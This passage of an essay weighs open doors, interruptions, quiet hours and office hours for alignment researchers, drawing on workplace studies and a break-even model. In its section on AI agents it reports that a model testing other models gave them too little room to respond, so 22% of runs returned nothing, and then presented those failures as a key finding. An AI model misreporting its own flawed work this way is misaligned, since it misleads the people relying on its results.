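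Copying a neighbour's error tracker is a much smaller decision than changing one's research. It is more like Lynagh's example of a colleague who notices that you are using a tool wrong than like a clue to a new problem. Adopting a tool also doesn't prove that the tool was any good. Firms that socialised and had moderately varied neighbours were the most likely to raise money, but the paper calls this evidence suggestive. Constellation's building is so large that most of its 250 weekly users probably sit more than 20 metres from most of the others, so much of the contact between organisations has to happen at meals.

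### An open room is not an open door

*The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration* (Bernstein and Turban, 2018) followed two large companies that took down walls at their headquarters in the hope of getting people to talk more. Employees wore badges that detected when two people were facing each other and taking turns to speak.

At the first company, 52 people moved from cubicles to an open floor. Their time in face-to-face conversation fell by 72%, from 5.8 hours a day to 1.7. They sent each other 56% more emails, and the number of words in their instant messages rose by 75%. Executives told the researchers that productivity, as measured by the company, had fallen. At the second company, 100 people spent about 70% less time talking face to face and exchanged between 22% and 50% more emails.

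Neither company had a comparison group that stayed in cubicles. The badges may also have counted some people who were merely near a discussion, since 5.8 hours is a lot of conversation for an ordinary working day. Still, the drop was large and happened at both companies. Bernstein and Turban think people sought privacy once everyone could see them. An employee with a question sees that a colleague is at their desk, but sends an email to avoid talking in front of others.

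This need not contradict the results from the retailer, because the two studies varied different things. At the retailer, which had an open-plan office, Emanuel and colleagues compared near and distant teammates and found that engineers got more feedback when they sat together. The employees in Bernstein and Turban's study sat about two metres from their neighbours both before and after the move, and only the partitions changed. Together, the results suggest that people talk more when they are close to each other and have some privacy.

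At Hamming's Bell Labs, a scientist with an office could leave the door open to show that visitors were welcome, and a visitor could try out a half-formed idea without the whole floor listening. People at open desks can't easily show that they welcome visitors, and the researchers in *The Seeker's Game* who kept their questions to themselves would presumably ask even fewer in a room full of strangers. However, both companies that Bernstein and Turban studied started with cubicles, so the study did not test private offices, with the doors open or shut.

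### The cost of an interruption

The drop in output at the retailer doesn't show how much harm interruptions do. Senior engineers may have written less code because colleagues interrupted them, or because reading and correcting other people's code takes hours.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke, in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), studied interruptions on their own in a laboratory. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager answering a backlog of emails. In some rounds a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question. Excluding the time spent on the questions, people took 22.8 minutes to answer twelve emails without interruptions and about 20.5 minutes with them. When interrupted, they made no more errors and were just as polite.

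The people who were interrupted worked faster, but their average stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort. Their emails were also somewhat shorter. Questions related to the emails were as disruptive as questions about how many hot dogs to order for the company party. This is a little discouraging for shared offices, because one might hope that an interruption from a fellow alignment researcher would be less disruptive than one from anyone else.

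The experiment does not show that interruptions are harmless to research. Each email took less than two minutes, so participants had little to lose when the telephone rang. Someone halfway through a proof may be holding an hour's worth of steps in mind, and can't make up for losing them by writing more briefly. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and a half, and the researchers did not know whether people would adapt to the stress over time or find it worse.

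Even the basic result is uncertain, because *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports that interruptions made tasks take longer and had no effect on stress. In any case, interruptions every two minutes are closer to a busy chat channel than to the one or two visits a day that Newport's commenter imagined at Bell Labs.

### The missing decade

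None of these studies tests Hamming's claim that people who keep their doors open are working on more important problems ten years later. Catalini comes closest, because he followed researchers for years after chance had changed their neighbours. But he measured which papers they cited and how often others cited their joint work. Being cited is a form of recognition, which Hamming also used to judge success, and recognition is an imperfect guide to importance. Catalini also knew only which building a lab was in, or for some labs which floor, so he couldn't tell whether researchers kept their doors open.

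A proper test would need to record how available each researcher was, preferably in randomly assigned offices. Years later, judges who didn't know where anyone had sat would rate the problems each researcher had chosen. This would be slow but possible in mathematics or chemistry. In alignment, the judges would also need to agree on which problems had mattered, and alignment researchers still disagree about that.

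## How can researchers combine contact with deep focus?

Nobody has measured the long-run benefit of an open door, but a researcher can work out how large it would have to be to make up for the interruptions. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

### A break-even example

Suppose a researcher with an open door produces 0.8 units of valuable work every year. A researcher with a closed door loses nothing to interruptions and starts at 1 unit a year, but their choice of problem drifts away from what matters, so the value of their work falls by 5% a year. After about 4.4 years, the closed-door researcher is producing less than 0.8 units a year. Their total output is still about 0.42 units higher at that point, and the open-door researcher doesn't catch up until about year 9.

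To try other numbers, let a be the open-door researcher's yearly output and T the number of years, so that their total is aT. The closed-door researcher's rate of output after t years is e^(−kt), where k = −ln(1 − yearly drift). Adding this up from the start to year T gives (1 − e^(−kT))/k. The two totals are equal when

(1 − e^(−kT))/k = aT

| Open-door output per year | Yearly drift behind the closed door | Closed door's yearly output falls behind after | Closed door's total falls behind after |
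|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 4.4 years | 9 years |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 0.6 | 5% | 10 years | 22 years |
| 0.6 | 20% | 2.3 years | 5 years |

The open door therefore works better in a fast-changing field, because a good choice of problem goes out of date quickly. However, some alignment researchers expect transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) within a few years, and think safety research has to be finished before then. Having so little time would favour the closed door. With three years left and 5% drift, the closed-door researcher produces about 2.8 units and the open-door researcher 2.4.

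However, people who expect transformative AI soon usually also expect the field to change fast, which strengthens the case for an open door even as the shorter time weakens it. Dividing both sides of the formula by T shows that k and T affect the comparison only through their product, so halving the time left and doubling k leaves it unchanged. With 20% drift, the open door produces more even over three years, 2.4 units compared with about 2.2.

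This makes the formula easier to apply, because researchers can probably guess how stale their work would become by a given date more easily than they can guess a yearly rate of drift. If interruptions reduce output by 20%, an open door is better when the closed-door researcher's work would be worth less than about 63% as much at the end of the period as at the start. If interruptions reduce output by 40%, the threshold is about a third.

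The example overstates the value of an open door by assuming that people who talk to colleagues never drift. If everyone in a building drifts together, they lose time to interruptions and get little in return. The example also understates that value by leaving out what visitors gain, which was most of the benefit at the online retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied.

The example also assumes that each door stays open or shut for years. If the closed-door researcher instead spent two weeks a year talking to colleagues, and this fully corrected their choice of problem, they would average about 0.94 units a year at 5% drift and 0.86 at 20%, more than the open-door researcher in both cases. Hamming's Friday afternoons took 10% of his week, so if they had fully corrected his course, he would have averaged about 0.9 units a year. Two weeks may be too little to correct a year's drift, but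 a researcher can agree with Hamming about closed doors without concluding that the door should stay open all day.

### If AI agents do more of the work

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could change these numbers. If they only doubled everyone's output, the break-even point would not change. But an agent can keep working while its user talks to a visitor, so interruptions delay less work. Agents may also speed up the whole field, so that a researcher's choice of problem becomes outdated sooner. Both effects favour the open door.

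Agents are making it faster to carry out a project that someone has already chosen. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. But METR had already chosen the problem and a clear measure of success, and Hamming thought these choices were what people get wrong behind closed doors.

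Models are weaker when the task is more open. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement in the paper, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

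This suggests that skill at choosing problems is becoming scarcer relative to skill at carrying out the work, but it may not be the scarcest skill. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the Epoch tests, models could propose promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into workable experiments. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A colleague who saw the results over lunch would probably have asked why so many answers were missing.

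Scientists who use AI also report that testing and checking now slow them down. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They mostly put this time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Many also spent substantial time verifying AI output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

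A backlog means that scientists have more ideas than they can test, so a researcher may need to be better than before at both testing ideas and choosing which to test first. The survey is less informative about alignment, where many experiments need only computers and waiting for a laboratory matters less.

Scientists in the survey also reported a shift towards safer questions. If this is common, some of the saved time is going into work that is easier to finish but matters less, which closely resembles the drift Hamming described. However, these are scientists' own impressions, and most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI.

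AI could also replace some of the conversation. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring new directions often asked it what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

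Researchers can consult a chatbot at any time without being interrupted by it, but it mostly answers the questions they think to ask, whereas Hamming valued clues he hadn't known to look for. And if models tend to reuse existing ideas, thousands of researchers consulting the same few models may converge on the same problems, even if they work in different buildings. A colleague from another field is a better source of unexpected clues for now, though the models are improving quickly. The leading models scored 65% on Epoch's tests in October 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored about 82% three weeks later.

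### Contact at intervals

The best experimental support for alternating between contact and isolation comes from *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018). People in groups of three each had 17 attempts, of up to 50 seconds, to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. In some groups, members saw one another's latest routes in every round. In others, they saw them only in every third round, or never.

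Groups in constant contact found the best possible route in 33.3% of trials, groups with no contact in 44.1%, and groups with intermittent contact in 48.3%. The advantage of intermittent over constant contact was statistically significant, but its advantage over no contact was not. On average, though, groups with intermittent contact found clearly better routes than groups with no contact, and routes as good as those of groups in constant contact.

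People who could always see each other's routes copied too early. Their groups tried an average of 21.4 different routes per trial, compared with 27.5 for groups with intermittent contact and 30.5 for groups with none. The largest improvements came when people in the intermittent groups saw each other's work after a period apart. Even the person in the lead improved, apparently because the others' worse routes contained some correct stretches that the leader's lacked.

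Time apart helped only when people used it to explore. In a second set of trials, participants could reload their own best earlier route with one click. They then tried far fewer new routes, and all three kinds of group found the best route in 38% to 39% of trials. Hamming made a similar complaint about scholars at the Institute for Advanced Study. A researcher who shuts the door and polishes last year's paper may get little from seeing colleagues afterwards.

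The puzzle differs from alignment research. Everyone had the same problem and learned at once how good each route was, so the experiment could not test whether contact helps people choose a better problem. Participants were also anonymous and never spoke, so they had neither the sharpening of ideas that Hamming enjoyed nor the fear of looking stupid that keeps some researchers in Berkeley quiet. Bernstein and colleagues left open how the best interval between contacts depends on the problem, and contact in a third of the rounds of a 14-minute task doesn't translate into a number of days a week. The experiment still gives a reason to doubt that constant contact is best, even for people who learn a lot from each other.

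### Arranged meetings

If occasional contact is enough, organisers can arrange it instead of waiting for people to meet in a corridor. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady and colleagues tested this at Harvard Medical School. As part of a grant competition, they randomly assigned researchers to 90-minute sessions to share information about their work. Being in the same session made two researchers 75% more likely to apply for a grant together.

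The chance that any given pair would apply together was very low to begin with, though. It rose from 0.16% to 0.28%, according to Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy. A room of 30 people contains 435 pairs, so at that rate two sessions would produce about one extra joint application. That may still make a 90-minute session worthwhile. Innovation Growth Lab estimates that the effect was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital or clinical area, and these researchers already shared an institution and had plenty of other ways to find each other.

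The sessions worked better for pairs in the same specialisation, whereas labs on the Paris campus that Catalini studied gained most from neighbours they had little in common with. Perhaps people can discover in 90 minutes that someone nearby works on their problem, but need more time to learn how a stranger's problem relates to their own. If so, short sessions suit people looking for collaborators, and an alignment researcher who wants to hear from outside the field needs longer or repeated contact.

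A joint application also doesn't show whether the project was important. The grant gave everyone in the room a reason to find a partner, which a meeting without funding might not do.

### Quiet time

With scheduled quiet time, people are available by default except during protected hours. Leslie Perlow, a management researcher, tried it with a team of 17 software engineers at a large American company and described the results in her 1999 paper *The Time Famine*. The engineers asked one another for help so often that they did much of their own work early in the morning, late at night or at weekends. They agreed on periods when nobody could interrupt anyone else, at first on three mornings a week.

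Many of the engineers felt more productive, and the team launched its product on time. But the study had no comparison team, and Perlow's presence may have made people keep to the rule. The team went back to its old habits after the experiment. Perlow blamed a culture that rewarded people for visibly rushing to deal with crises, which the quiet hours had not changed.

Quiet time has an advantage over shutting one's own door, because everyone knows when it will end. A colleague with a question at ten o'clock can save it for noon, and may answer it before then. Mark and colleagues found that even a relevant question is disruptive, so moving it to a better time has some value.

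Quiet hours work only if everyone nearby follows them. That is easier to arrange for one team with one manager than for a shared alignment office, where dozens of organisations keep different hours. A shared office could more easily set aside quiet rooms or a quiet floor, so that only people who choose to sit there have to be quiet.

### Office hours

A researcher can announce weekly office hours, when anyone may come with questions, and work undisturbed for the rest of the week. Two office hours in a 40-hour week take 5% of the researcher's time, a quarter of the loss assumed for the open door in the example above, although some visits will create further work.

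Alignment programmes already use similar arrangements. AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group, has offered free "navigation calls" that newcomers can book to discuss how they might contribute to the field. Mentoring programmes such as MATS rely on regular meetings between participants and mentors. These meetings protect mentors' time in much the same way, but are open only to people the programme has accepted.

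A fixed, announced hour also helps visitors who are afraid to ask basic questions, like the young researcher in *The Seeker's Game*, because they know that questions are welcome and that they aren't interrupting. A senior researcher who wants to train newcomers without giving up the whole week should probably start by setting one.

Office hours are much less useful for Hamming's purpose, because visitors have to know that they have a question and whom to ask. Someone working on slightly the wrong problem usually doesn't know it, so they have no reason to come. Visitors mostly come because the host already understands the subject they're asking about, so the host hears few of the unexpected clues that Hamming got by sitting with physicists and chemists.

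Hosts can also learn from their office hours by asking visitors questions. They could ask about important problems, as Hamming asked the chemists, and a visitor from another organisation might well have an answer the host hasn't heard. But hosts would probably learn more by spending another hour visiting someone else, as Hamming did with Ed Gilbert.

### Meals, seminars, visits and private rooms

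Shared meals are better than office hours for picking up unexpected clues, because people can join without having a question. They also disrupt concentration little, since people have to stop to eat anyway. But people choose company they already know, as the tenants of the co-working building did at their Friday lunches. To meet new people at Constellation's daily meals, a researcher still has to choose to sit with them.

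An outside speaker at a seminar can introduce a whole group to something none of them would have looked for, which is especially useful if they all read the same forums. But most of the audience doesn't get to try out their own ideas during a seminar, so it works best with a meal afterwards where they can discuss them.

Short visits, similar to the two weeks a year in the invented example, suit researchers who live elsewhere or who concentrate badly in Berkeley. They are less likely to start collaborations, which took two or more years to appear in Paris. A stay of three to six months, like Constellation's visiting fellowships, gives relationships more time to form, and Catalini's results suggest that researchers can keep them up from a distance afterwards.

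All of these provide contact, but a researcher who uses them still needs somewhere to concentrate. A private room within a short walk of a shared kitchen would let them work on a proof with the door shut in the morning and eat with strangers at noon. Private rooms take more space per person than open desks, which matters when rent is the largest cost, as it was at Lightcone. An office that can't afford one for everybody could let people book a few rooms by the half day and keep the lunch tables open to everyone.
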